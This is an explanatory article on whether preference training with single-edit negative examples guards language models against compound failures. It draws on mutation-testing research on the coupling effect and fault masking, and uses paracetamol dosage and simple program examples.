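# Does Training on Single-Error Examples Protect AI Models Against Compound Failures?

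## Single-edit training examples, compound failures and mutation analysis

After a large language model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, developers usually finish its training with preference pairs. A preference pair is two candidate outputs for the same prompt, one better and one worse, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce the better kind. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on fragile safety training, introduces the method with an example in which the better output is a refusal and the worse one is a harmful answer.

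A refusal and a harmful answer differ in almost every word. Some trainers build much closer pairs by taking a good output and changing one small thing so that it becomes wrong or unsafe. The changed copy, called a single-edit negative, is used as the worse example in the pair.

Many serious failures are compound, meaning that they involve two or more errors or steps, which may add up, hide one another, trigger one another, or do harm only in combination. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training on single-edit negatives protects a model against such failures, by training a model on single edits and then measuring how it handles combinations of them. Any answer therefore has to rest on indirect evidence. Much of it comes from mutation analysis, a branch of software testing whose researchers have asked since the 1970s whether tests that catch small artificial faults also catch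 complicated ones.

### A dosage example

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how to take paracetamol for a headache. A good answer recommends 500 mg four times a day, or 2 g in total. *Paracetamol for adults*, guidance from Britain's National Health Service, sets one dose at one or two 500 mg tablets and the usual maximum at eight tablets (4 g) in 24 hours.

Edit A raises each dose to 1 g. Edit B keeps the original dose but adds a cold remedy that contains another 2 g of paracetamol a day. The *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2026) for one such cold and flu tablet, from Ireland's Health Products Regulatory Authority, lists 250 mg of paracetamol per tablet, two tablets per dose and up to four doses a day. Edit C, included for contrast, is dangerous on its own.

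| Answer | Painkiller per day | Paracetamol from cold remedy | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 × 500 mg | none | 2 g |
| Edit A | 4 × 1 g | none | 4 g |
| Edit B | 4 × 500 mg | 2 g | 4 g |
| Edits A and B | 4 × 1 g | 2 g | 6 g |
| Edit C | 4 × 2 g | none | 8 g |

The NHS and Ireland's Health Products Regulatory Authority both tell people to avoid taking two paracetamol products at once, so a rater who knew that advice would mark Edit B down, even though its total dose stays within the limit. The combined answer exceeds the limit by 2 g every day, and the Irish regulator describes liver damage as likely in adults who exceed the recommended amounts.

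A trainer who checked answers only against the daily maximum would pass Edits A and B and use only Edit C as a negative. From that pair a model could learn at least two rules, one against very large single doses and one against exceeding 4 g of paracetamol a day, summed over all products. Both rules fit the training pair, but only the second rejects the 6 g answer, because every single dose in that answer is one the NHS allows.

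### How a preference pair changes a model

Training works by pushing down a number called the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write the loss for preference pairs in a form that covers many of the common methods:

L(θ) = E[ ℓ( ln π(y⁺|x) − ln π(y⁻|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the dispreferred one. The probability that the model writes y in response to x is π(y|x), which depends on θ, the model's adjustable parameters. E is the average over all pairs in the training set, and ln is the natural logarithm. The function ℓ turns the gap between the two log probabilities into a penalty. Its shape varies by method, but near the starting point a wider gap always means a smaller penalty.

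In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the penalty is −ln σ(β(g − g₀)). Here g is the gap in the model being trained, and g₀ is the same gap in a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this training. The constant β scales the difference, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With such a copy as the reference, g equals g₀ at the start, so the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. If β is 1, widening the gap by 2 lowers the penalty to about 0.13. Because the penalty depends only on the gap, it falls when the good output becomes more probable, but also when both outputs become less probable and the bad one drops faster.

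The closeness of the two answers matters in this formula. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and π(y|x) is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. The original paracetamol answer and Edit C share every token up to the dose, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the subtraction. The remaining terms are for the dose and the words after it, whose probabilities differ because they now follow a different dose. Two independently written answers would leave hundreds of differing terms, most of them unrelated to safety.

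Preference pairs can also train a detector, a model that judges outputs instead of writing them. This is usually a reward model, which gives each output a score r(x, y). *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its standard loss, which reduces to −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The structure is the same, with scores in place of log probabilities. However, evidence that a detector marks down the 6 g answer is not automatically evidence that a writer never produces it, or vice versa.

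### Where the worse output comes from

An output is on-policy if the model being trained produced it. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled several responses to each prompt from their own model, had a judge model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For safety prompts, the judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the developers kept a pair only if the best response scored above 3 and beat the worst by at least one point. The mistakes in the rejected (lowest-scoring) responses are therefore on-policy, and one response may contain any number of them.

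Trainers can also draw both outputs from a fixed dataset, often one that other models wrote. Sun and colleagues compared this static data with on-policy data by each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. One round of on-policy training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 9.5 percentage points, while static data raised it by 3.1. Zephyr-7B gained more from static data, at 12.7 points, than from on-policy data, at 5.6. They suggest that a model benefits from diverse examples early in alignment and from high-quality examples later. The static data consisted of whole responses, not edited copies, so the comparison is only a loose guide to single-edit training.

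Constructed outputs are text that someone deliberately altered or wrote for training. A single-edit negative can therefore have a mixed origin, because the model being trained may have written most of the text while the trainer chose the error.

### Why trainers use small edits

The main attraction is that the trainer knows exactly what is wrong. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models that solve problems with pictures and text. They point out that naturally wrong solutions "may contain several interacting errors". So they take a correct solution from the current model, ask a stronger model to rewrite exactly one step, and run an automatic check that nothing else changed materially. Each pair then yields exercises in which the model must notice the error, find the step that contains it, and pick the correct version. This part of the training data excludes interacting errors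 on purpose, because they make it unclear what the model should learn. (The same model does see naturally wrong solutions in other exercises.)

A similar argument applies to everyday answers. Two independently written responses differ in tone, length and layout as well as in quality, and the pair doesn't show which difference earned the preference. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove the irrelevant differences by having a stronger model minimally revise a weaker model's answers. Of four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, the one with revised pairs produced the best-performing model. However, the revised pairs still differed by 1,108 character edits on average, against 1,258 for pairs in which a judge chose between two of the weaker model's own answers, and a revision could improve several details at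 once. The experiment supports using close pairs, but it did not test pairs with a single difference.

Edited examples are also easy to produce. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model inserts errors into its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The prompt specifies the kind of error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term, and the model changes around ten tokens in a step. No one has to label the result, because the edited version is already known to be worse. After training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 52.2 to 59.9 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 85.4 to 88.4 percent on the easier GSM8K. These gains can't be attributed to the edits alone, because the training set also contained ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

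Natural errors of the right kind are sometimes unavailable. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples wrong answers from the model, but swaps an operator or flips a sign when the model keeps getting easy problems right. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), on extracting information from pairs of narratives, uses a similar fallback. Scarcity is worse in safety work on agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. According to *StepGuard* (2026), unsafe runs in the real world are too rare to train a step-by-step safety monitor at scale. *StepGuard* therefore generates an unsafe run, keeps everything before the risky point, and writes safe continuations from there. AuraGen, a data generator described in *DRAFT* (2026), inserts labelled risks into harmless runs to train guard models. Both methods control where the danger enters,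 although a rewritten continuation is a much larger change than a single edit.

Test sets for detectors also use edits. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled pairs of agent runs for testing reward models. Of these runs, 70 percent were natural, 22 percent were perturbed and 8 percent were altered by fixed rules. Their smallest edits target "one intended degradation at a time". In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed between one and three points in a safe run, so some of the resulting failures contain several errors. They built that collection for evaluation, not for training.

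Artificial edits can leave superficial traces for a model to exploit, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives as a reason to avoid them. The dosage example contains such a trace, because the original answer gives the dose in milligrams and Edit C gives it in grams. If a training set repeated that pattern, a model could learn to avoid the letter "g" after a number without learning anything about paracetamol.

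### Mutation analysis in brief

Software testers face a related problem. A program may pass every test because it is correct or because the tests are weak, and mutation analysis helps tell these cases apart. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton.

In mutation analysis, a tester makes copies of a program, each with one small artificial fault. Each copy is a mutant, and the rule that produces it, such as "replace *and* with *or*", is a mutation operator. The tester then runs the test suite, a collection of inputs, on the original and on every mutant. If at least one test gives a different result on the mutant, that test kills it. Otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants, excluding equivalent mutants, which no test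 can kill because they behave exactly like the original. A low score indicates weak tests, since the tester already knows that the mutants are faulty.

For example, a short program might check a day's paracetamol intake. It multiplies the dose by the number of doses, adds the amount from other products, and reports "within the limit" if the result is at most 4 g. One mutant replaces "at most 4 g" with "less than 4 g". Another adds the dose to the number of doses instead of multiplying them. A third subtracts the amount from other products instead of adding it.

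Suppose the suite has one test, in which someone takes 1 g four times and nothing else. The original program calculates 4 g and accepts it as within the limit. The "less than" mutant rejects this total, and the mutant with the wrong multiplication calculates 5 g and rejects that, so the test kills both. The subtraction mutant survives because subtracting zero changes nothing, and the mutation score is two thirds. Its survival shows that the suite needs a test with a second product. If a second test adds 2 g from a cold remedy to the same doses, the original calculates 6 g and rejects it, while the subtraction mutant calculates 2 g and accepts it. This test kills the last mutant and raises the score to 1.

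A higher-order mutant contains two or more faults. Testers usually leave such mutants out because there are far too many, with almost 500,000 possible pairs from 1,000 single faults. Two hypotheses from a 1978 paper by DeMillo and colleagues justify the omission. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code close to the correct version, so a few small changes would repair it. The coupling effect, as originally worded, is that test data sensitive enough to expose all simple errors will implicitly expose more complex ones too. Offutt later defined a simple fault as one syntactic change and a complex fault as more than one, and made the weaker claim that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex ones. That may be enough for software testing, but in safety work the remaining cases may matter most.

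### The analogy and its premises

Mutation analysis closely resembles single-edit training in technique. Xu and colleagues instruct their model to replace, swap or delete parts of a solution, and Jia and Harman describe typical mutation operators as replacing, inserting or deleting parts of a program.

| Mutation analysis | Preference training | Dosage example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Good output | 500 mg four times a day |
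| Mutant | Single-edit negative | Edit C, with doses of 2 g |
| Test suite | The model's learned discrimination between good and bad outputs | Whatever the model has learned that counts against Edit C |
| Killing a mutant | Giving the edited output a lower score or probability than the good one | Ranking Edit C below the original |
| Complex fault | Compound failure | Edits A and B together, 6 g a day |

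If the analogy held fully, a model that reliably rejected single-edit negatives would also reject most compound failures. That conclusion depends on four premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

For training on single errors to protect against compound ones, the two must be coupled. Whatever makes the model reject 2 g doses of paracetamol must also make it reject 1 g doses taken with a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. A model that has learned to add up the day's paracetamol will reject the combination, but one that has learned only to reject large doses has no basis for doing so.

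Each edit must also introduce a real failure. A careless trainer might mistake Edit A for an overdose and label it the worse answer, although 4 g a day is within the usual maximum. Training would then teach the model to avoid a legitimate dose, and success on that pair would not be evidence of safety.

The counterpart to the competent programmer hypothesis is that a model's own errors are close to good outputs and resemble the edits. This is surely true of some errors, but a model might also recommend 6 g because it has lost track of a cold remedy that the user mentioned twenty messages earlier. Changing a number in a finished answer does not imitate that kind of error.

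The last premise, that learning behaves like testing, is probably the weakest. A test is a fixed input, and anyone can check whether it kills a given mutant, whereas a model's tendency to tell good answers from faulty ones shifts with every training update, and the trainer can observe it only through the model's behaviour. When a mutant survives, the tester looks at the fault and writes a test for it. Training instead makes whatever parameter change widens the gap, and that change may concern the unit rather than the dose. A test can also compare each answer with the original, which would kill Edit A, Edit B and the 6 g answer because none of them matches it. A deployed model has no original to compare with when a new user asks about a different medicine.

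## The coupling effect: do tests for simple faults catch complex ones?

Coupling between simple and complex faults is easier to test for in programs than in a model's answers, because faults in programs are much easier to insert and count.

### The hypothesis and its two versions

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) states the coupling effect without qualification, although its abstract claims only that the effect holds "in many cases". They treated it as an empirical principle and had no hope of a general proof. Their evidence was a selection of more than 22,000 higher-order mutants, all of which the tests killed.

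The coupling effect can be proved for very restricted kinds of program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, proved it for decision tables. Each rule in a decision table sets conditions to "yes", "no" or "don't care" and lists the actions to take when the conditions match. Each of their mutants changes one "don't care" to a "yes" or a "no". They proved that tests which exercise every rule and kill every non-equivalent mutant also distinguish the table from all other consistent tables with the same conditions and actions, however many entries differ. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has over a million possible inputs, but at most 400 tests are needed to kill its mutants.

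The proof requires every rule to have a distinct set of actions, so coupling here depends on how well an observer can tell from the output which rule applied. Without that requirement the proof fails, and Budd and colleagues give a counterexample of two tables that behave differently even though they agree on a set of tests that kills every mutant of one of them.

*The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) explains that Offutt later split the hypothesis in two. The mutation coupling effect is the claim that tests which kill all first-order mutants (programs with one artificial fault) will kill most higher-order mutants (those with several). The general coupling effect is the same claim about faults of any kind, including those programmers introduce. Counting killed mutants can support only the mutation version, but a safety trainer would need something closer to the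 general one.

In an earlier, small adversarial trial, Budd and colleagues gave a skilled programmer 11 programs containing 25 known errors from the testing literature. They asked for tests that would kill all of a faulty program's mutants but not reveal the error in the program itself. The programmer managed this for 5 of the 25 errors, and 3 of those 5 involved missing code, which small changes to existing code imitate poorly.

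### Pairs and triples of artificial faults

Two faults together can escape tests that catch each one separately. The earlier program that checks a day's paracetamol dosage had a mutant that adds the dose to the number of doses instead of multiplying them. Another mutant might raise the limit from 4 g to 5 g. The table gives each version's total and verdict for a person who takes no other product.

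| Input | Original | Wrong addition | Wrong limit | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g four times | 4 g, within | 5 g, over | 4 g, within | 5 g, within |
| 1 g five times | 5 g, over | 6 g, over | 5 g, within | 6 g, over |
| 2 g three times | 6 g, over | 5 g, over | 6 g, over | 5 g, within |

The input "1 g four times" kills the mutant with the wrong addition, and "1 g five times" kills the one with the wrong limit. Neither kills the mutant with both faults, because on these inputs the higher limit makes up for the wrong total. This is called masking, which happens when one fault cancels the visible effect of another on a given input. More tests with 1 g doses wouldn't help, since the double mutant gives the right verdict on all of them. But it wrongly accepts 2 g three times a day, which is 6 g.

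Because anyone can construct such cases, the coupling effect can only be probabilistic, as Liu also says in reading notes on Offutt's 1992 paper. The practical question is how often masking happens.

Offutt measured this on three Fortran programs, each under 30 lines long. Bybro (2003), in *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs*, reports the counts for one of them, which had 951 first-order mutants and 350,982 second-order mutants. A test set that killed all the first-order mutants also killed all but ten of the second-order ones, or 99.997 percent.

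The 951 single faults in Offutt's program could form about 143 million triples, so Offutt ran only a sample of third-order mutants. Gopinath and colleagues, summarizing this work and an earlier study by Lipton and Sayward, report that tests killed up to 99 percent of second-order mutants and 99 percent of the sampled third-order mutants.

One reason for the high rates is that a pair of faults gives the tests two chances to detect a fault. Suppose a test suite catches 90 percent of single faults. If the faults in a pair are independent and never mask each other, the suite misses both in only 1 percent of pairs and catches the other 99 percent. Offutt found the same pattern in a second experiment, where weaker tests that missed some first-order mutants killed a larger share of the second-order ones. A detector would have the same advantage with an answer that contains two errors of kinds it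 already recognizes.

### Wah's model of long programs

In work published between 1995 and 2003, Wah tried to explain the results mathematically. The model treats a program as a chain of q functions, each of which takes one of n possible values and returns one of the same n. A fault replaces a function with a different one, and all replacements are equally likely. For a chain of two functions and a single test that catches each fault alone, Bybro gives the chance that the test also catches both faults together as roughly 1 − 1/n when n is large.

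Tests are more likely to miss errors in longer chains of functions, because a correct function later in the chain may happen to turn a wrong value back into the right one. Gopinath and colleagues report Wah's rule of thumb that a program with several faults passes a test with probability (p + 1)/n, where p is the number of fault-free functions after the last faulty one.

If n is 1,000 and the program has two functions, both faulty, then p is 0 and the chance of passing one test is 0.1 percent. If it has 500 functions and only the first two are faulty, p is 498 and the chance is 49.9 percent. In this model, the coupling effect therefore weakens as programs get longer and becomes unreliable once the number of functions approaches the number of possible values.

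Wah also estimated how many faulty combinations would escape in total. With r tests, the expected number is

(1/nʳ) Σ (2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)(q − k + 1)ʳ

The sum runs over k = 1 to q, where k is the position of the last faulty function. The first bracket counts the ways to place at least one other fault before it, and the second reflects the chance that the error disappears in the rest of the chain. With n = 1,000 and one test, a chain of 10 functions has 1,013 combinations of two or more faults, of which about 2 escape. A chain of 20 functions has over a million combinations, of which about 2,100 escape. The share that escapes stays close to 0.2 percent, while the number that escape grows about a thousandfold. The share is relevant to a tester who cares about the average program, but the number matters to someone defending against an attacker who searches for combinations.

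Wah also found that trimming a test set to save time makes masking more dangerous, because each fault may then have only one test that detects it. Wah recommended overlapping tests instead, each able to detect nearly all the faults under consideration.

### How often a second fault hides the first

Gopinath and colleagues objected that Wah's model is too far from real programs, whose functions usually have different sets of inputs and outputs. They also defined κ (kappa) as the probability that a test that catches a fault on its own will still catch it after someone adds another fault. Their composite fault hypothesis is that κ is high.

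Their derivation covers faults that can be separated into two consecutive functions. The program applies g to the input and then h to the result. In the dosage program, g calculates the total and h compares it with the limit. Let m be the number of values g can pass to h, and n the number of possible final outputs.

1. A fault changes g into gₐ, and a test with input i₀ catches it. The faulty function must therefore pass on a different value, so gₐ(i₀) ≠ g(i₀). For "1 g four times", h receives 5 g instead of 4 g.
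2. Another fault changes h into some function h_b. It masks the first fault on this test only if the final output is correct again, that is, if h_b(gₐ(i₀)) = h(g(i₀)). In the example, h_b must answer "within" when it receives 5 g.
3. There are nᵐ possible functions from m values to n outputs, because each of the m values can have any of the n outputs.
4. Masking fixes the output for one of those values and leaves the other m − 1 free. That leaves nᵐ⁻¹ functions that mask the fault.
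5. If all the functions are equally likely, the chance of masking is nᵐ⁻¹/nᵐ = 1/n. Hence κ = 1 − 1/n.

For example, if the total can only be 4, 5 or 6 g and the verdict can only be "within" or "over", there are 2³ = 8 possible versions of h. Four of them return "within" for 5 g, so half mask the fault.

The value of κ depends only on the number of possible outputs, not on m. It is 0.5 with 2 outputs, 0.9 with 10, and 0.999 with 1,000. If the dosage program printed the total instead of a verdict, the tester would see 5 g where 4 g should be, and raising the limit could not hide the addition error.

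Unlike Wah, Gopinath and colleagues conclude that masking does not become more common in longer programs. They reason that the test has already caught each fault by itself, so they count any correct functions next to a faulty one as part of that faulty function. Extra passes through a loop do not make masking more common either. After one pass, 1/n of errors are hidden and (n − 1)/n are visible. Another pass hides 1/n of each group, so the total hidden share is still 1/n² + (n − 1)/n² = 1/n.

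The assumption that all replacement functions are equally likely is unrealistic. A programmer who makes a mistake in a sorting routine almost never produces one that shuffles. Gopinath and colleagues argue that this should make masking even rarer, because a slightly faulty version of h agrees with h on most values and so should usually let through an error that h lets through. They acknowledge that this part of the argument needs experimental support. Their reasoning seems right on average, but in the dosage program the wrong limit changes h only for totals above 4 g and up to 5 g, and the wrong addition produces a total in that range.

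The theory also covers inputs that neither fault affects alone. According to Gopinath and colleagues, two separable faults can't produce a wrong output on such an input. They say this can happen only with strong interactions, in which the faults cannot be separated into two functions. The claim holds if "affects" includes any change to the value that g passes to h, but not if an observer sees only the final verdict. For "2 g three times", the wrong addition and the wrong limit each give the correct verdict alone, but together they wrongly approve 6 g, even though the faults are separable.

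### When the only outputs are "safe" and "unsafe"

Applying the formula to language models is a loose inference, because it was derived for programs and an answer is not a chain of functions. A detector that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" has two possible outputs, so n = 2 and κ is 0.5. A test that recognizes one error would then have only an even chance of still recognizing it after another error was added.

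A reward model's score looks more favourable because it can take many values, but a developer who blocks every answer below some threshold reduces it to two outcomes again. Two errors could also cancel in the score, as they do in the dosage program.

The one-half figure applies to a single test, so it does not imply that detectors miss half of all compound failures. If ten independent tests each caught the original fault, the chance that another fault would mask it on all ten is 1 in 1,024. But tests are often not independent. In the example above, every test with 1 g doses has the same blind spot. A detector in use may also judge each answer only once.

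Programs with two possible outputs can also have structure that prevents one fault from masking another. In *Fault Classes and Fault Coupling in Boolean Specifications*, Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) studied logical expressions, whose value is always true or false. They proved that for some important classes of fault, in expressions built from a restricted set of operators, tests that detect faults separately always detect them in combination. In *Formal analysis of coupling hypothesis for logical faults*, Kapoor (2006) proved that the coupling hypothesis holds for a large number of logical fault classes. So although counting functions gives no reassurance when the output has only two values, knowing how the faults arise may. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of fault classes for what a language model writes.

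### Real changes in 25 Apache projects

Nearly all studies of the coupling effect use small programs and artificial faults, according to the description of Mälardalen University's *EXACT* project, which set out to study large systems. Gopinath and colleagues went further than most by using the recorded histories of 25 Apache Commons projects, which are widely used Java libraries.

They reversed each past change to a project in the latest version of the code, keeping the current tests. If the change had fixed a bug, reversing it brought the bug back. They discarded reversals that didn't compile, ran the full test suite on the rest, and kept as faults only those that made at least one test fail. Some of these faults were probably missing features rather than bugs, but all came from edits that programmers had made.

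Next they joined faults from the same project in random pairs, using at most 100 pairs per project. After they removed pairs that didn't compile, 1,126 remained. For each pair, they counted the tests that caught the faults separately, then counted how many of those tests still failed when both faults were present. They estimated κ as the slope of a line fitted through these counts, which was 0.999, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.998 to 1.000.

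Each of the 1,126 pairs remained detectable by tests that had caught its parts, though in 56 pairs the combination was harder to detect than the parts. Gopinath and colleagues say their results are the first confirmation of the general coupling effect, rather than the version about mutants.

The pooled figure hides some variation, because a line fitted this way depends most on pairs that fail many tests, where losing one or two makes little difference. In commons-beanutils, an average of 4.8 tests caught the faults separately but only 1.6 caught the pair, a loss of two thirds. That project had only five usable faults, and so at most ten pairs, which is too few to support a general conclusion. But the result fits a broader pattern in the data, where combining faults reduced the number of failing tests mainly for faults that few tests had caught separately.

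Gopinath and colleagues tested larger combinations on commons-math, a library of about 85,000 lines. They joined between 2 and 64 faults at random and obtained 342 combinations that compiled. They estimated κ at 0.99 (confidence interval 0.988 to 0.991). The table gives their averages per combination and the share of detections lost, calculated from those averages.

| Faults combined | Tests that caught them separately | Tests that stopped failing | Share lost | Tests that newly failed |
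|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.67 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 14.67 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 30.53 | 0.17 | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 16 | 59.25 | 0.42 | 0.7% | 0.25 |
| 32 | 109.85 | 1.37 | 1.2% | 0.48 |
| 64 | 220.25 | 3.00 | 1.4% | 2.25 |

The theory predicts that the share lost stays constant as faults accumulate, but here it roughly triples between 2 faults and 64. It remains small, and more than 200 tests fail at 64 faults, so the program is clearly broken. The last column counts tests that failed only when the faults were combined, which Gopinath and colleagues use as a rough sign that the faults together produced new behaviour. There were no such failures among the pairs, but an average of more than two per combination at 64 faults.

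### Unrelated pairs and discarded changes

Random pairing probably inflates these results. Two changes picked at random from 85,000 lines of mathematical code are likely to concern different things, such as matrix operations and random number generation. Neither change can then affect the tests for the other, so κ for that pair is 1 regardless of how faults behave when they interact.

Suppose unrelated pairs have a κ of exactly 1. If they make up 99 percent of all pairs, an overall κ of 0.999 means a κ of 0.9 among the related pairs. If only one pair in 500 is related, the same overall figure means a κ of 0.5 among the related pairs. We can't tell these situations apart without knowing how many pairs touched the same code. Errors in a single chatbot answer are much more likely to be related, because they all concern the same question and the same user.

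Offutt's experiments don't have this weakness, since two faults in a program of fewer than 30 lines often involve the same variables, but they rely on artificial faults. Early experiments on six Cobol programs, also with artificial faults, compared random pairs of faults with pairs that involved the same variable or constant. The related pairs escaped detection more often, although the rate never went above about 0.2 percent in any program. This is some evidence that masking stays rare even among related faults, at least in code.

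Discarding changes that made no test fail creates a more serious gap for safety. By Gopinath and colleagues' project counts, 5,208 reversed changes compiled, and only 510 of them made a test fail. The study never paired the other 90 percent with other changes. Many were surely harmless in any combination, such as edits to comments or tidier versions of the same code. But some may have been faults that do damage only alongside another fault, and the study could not find them.

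One of the regressions includes a term for combinations of faults that are detectable even though the individual faults are not. The data contained no undetected individual faults, so this term was extrapolated from faults that tests had caught. Its estimate across all 25 projects was −0.04 tests, which is impossible because a count can't be negative.

The paracetamol answers are an example of this gap. Edit A (four doses of 1 g) and Edit B (the original dose plus a cold remedy) each keep the daily total at 4 g, so a test against the daily maximum passes both. The Apache study would have excluded changes like these before pairing. Its κ of 0.999 measures how often an error that a test catches alone is still caught when combined with another, so it doesn't apply to these edits.

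The Cobol experiments included a similar test, which paired mutants that a tester had judged equivalent to the original program. In every program, fewer than 1 percent of these pairs changed any test result. The rate could easily be higher for medical advice, because doses add up towards a shared limit and two increases that are each acceptable will often be too much together. Most pairs of harmless edits to a program don't add up in this way.

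## Faults that hide, create or trigger one another

Edit A or edit B alone keeps the day's paracetamol at 4 g, but together they raise it to 6 g. One error in an answer may also hide another, or lead the model to make another. Training on single errors would not help equally in all these cases.

### Four relations between two errors

*Debugging the Undebuggable* (Al-Bataineh, 2025) sorts pairs of program faults into four relations: independence, masking, synergy and cascading. With small changes, the same relations fit errors in a chatbot's answer.

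Two errors accumulate independently if each causes the same failure whether or not the other is present. An answer that recommends 2 g doses of paracetamol and claims that the tablets never expire contains two such errors. In masking, one error hides the effect of another. In joint harm, which Al-Bataineh calls synergy, two errors together cause a failure that neither causes alone. In a cascade, the first error causes the second.

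A companion paper, *Towards Interaction-Aware Validation Oracles for Multi-Fault Program Repair* (2025), proposes telling the relations apart by repairing one fault at a time and rerunning the tests. The table adapts this method to an answer in which someone corrects one error and repeats the check.

| Relation | Each error alone | Both together | After correcting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accumulation | Both fail | Fails, and both errors show | The other error still shows |
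| Masking | At least one fails | That failure disappears | The hidden failure appears |
| Joint harm | Both pass | Fails | The failure disappears, whichever error goes |
| Cascade | The second doesn't arise without the first | The second error shows | Correcting the first removes both |

The last two rows differ from Al-Bataineh's checks, which don't match the definitions in the same paper. The check for synergy is that a failing test passes only after both repairs. But if neither fault does damage alone, repairing either one should be enough. A test that needs both repairs suggests that each fault breaks it separately. The check for cascading is that a repair makes another test start failing. That happens when a repair uncovers a masked fault, whereas repairing the first fault in a cascade should make the second inactive again.

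The formal definition of synergy has a similar problem. No pair of faults could satisfy it, because it requires each fault both to cause an observable failure alone and to cause none alone. The plain-language definitions are more useful. Neither paper measures how often the relations occur.

### Errors that cancel out, and errors that drown others out

Suppose a doctor has prescribed 400 mg a day of a liquid medicine that contains 20 mg per millilitre, and the patient asks a chatbot how much to take. The chatbot could misread the prescription as 800 mg, which would double the volume, or misread the strength as 40 mg per millilitre, which would halve it.

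| Answer | Dose used | Strength used | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 mg | 20 mg/ml | 20 ml |
| Wrong dose | 800 mg | 20 mg/ml | 40 ml |
| Wrong strength | 400 mg | 40 mg/ml | 10 ml |
| Both errors | 800 mg | 40 mg/ml | 20 ml |

The answer with both errors gives the right volume. If someone corrects only the strength, the patient will take twice the prescribed dose.

In the dosage program from the previous section, a wrong limit made up for a wrong total on only some inputs, so a better choice of test could expose both errors. Here, if the chatbot always doubled both the dose and the strength, the final volume would be correct for every prescription, because 2x/2y equals x/y. Only a check that compares the dose in the working with the prescription, and the strength with the label, would find the errors.

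Training could run into the same difficulty. If a model habitually made both errors and training on single-edit negatives corrected only one, its answers would be worse until training corrected the other too.

One failure can also mask another without cancelling it, if it is disruptive enough to keep the other from being seen. The companion paper includes a short function that converts sensor readings into temperatures. It takes the last digit of the reading, subtracts five, and divides by the result, so a reading of 25 makes it divide by zero and crash. The function also uses a wrong conversion formula further down, but a test with a reading of 25 can't reveal this until the crash is fixed.

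This kind of masking is fairly harmless for a detector that only has to accept or reject an output, because the crash is reason enough to reject. It matters more to someone trying to find every fault. A rater who rejects an answer for recommending 2 g doses may never reach the false claim about expiry dates, and the preference label won't show whether the rater noticed it.

### Harm that needs both errors, and errors that lead to others

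When steps in an answer are harmful only in combination, no single step is the error. In the 6 g answer, going back to 500 mg doses brings the total down to 4 g, and so does dropping the cold remedy. Raters who are asked to mark the one wrong step therefore have to choose arbitrarily. If they mark the 1 g doses, the model learns to avoid a dose that the NHS allows.

Whether a failure counts as joint harm also depends on the check. If the check applies the advice against taking two paracetamol products at once, Edit B fails alone, and adding Edit A only makes the failure more serious. A trainer could therefore turn some cases of joint harm into single errors by adopting a stricter rule, but that rule would also reject some answers that would have done no harm.

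Cascades work differently in programs and in language models. In Al-Bataineh's model, the second fault is already in the program but inactive, and the first fault changes the route through the code so that the second one runs. A language model continues from its own text, so one error can lead it to write a new one.

For example, a chatbot might wrongly state that a paracetamol tablet contains 250 mg and then recommend four tablets for a 1 g dose. The arithmetic is correct given the wrong strength, but four ordinary 500 mg tablets contain 2 g. If someone corrects only the strength in the finished answer, "four tablets" remains and the errors look independent. The cascade shows up only when the model rewrites everything after the correction. If it then recommends two tablets, the wrong strength caused the wrong count.

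### Faults that can't be pulled apart

The derivation of κ covered only separable faults, which fit into two consecutive functions, g and h. Gopinath and colleagues call the interaction between such faults weak. They call it strong when the faults can't be separated, and they treat the combination as a new fault.

Their example is a function that swaps two values. In Python, this takes one line, `x, y = y, x`, which puts the old value of y into x and the old value of x into y. A programmer could get either or both of the letters on the right-hand side wrong.

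| Version | Code | Result for x = 1, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `x, y = y, x` | 2, 1 |
| First letter wrong | `x, y = x, x` | 1, 1 |
| Second letter wrong | `x, y = y, y` | 2, 2 |
| Both wrong | `x, y = x, y` | 1, 2 |

The function loses one of the two values when one letter is wrong, but returns both values when both letters are wrong. The two faults are therefore not separable. If they were, the version with both would consist of a faulty first step followed by a faulty second step, and no later step could restore the value lost in the first. Gopinath and colleagues reach the same conclusion by checking the four functions that can result from choosing x or y for each position, and they infer that no compiler could remove the interaction.

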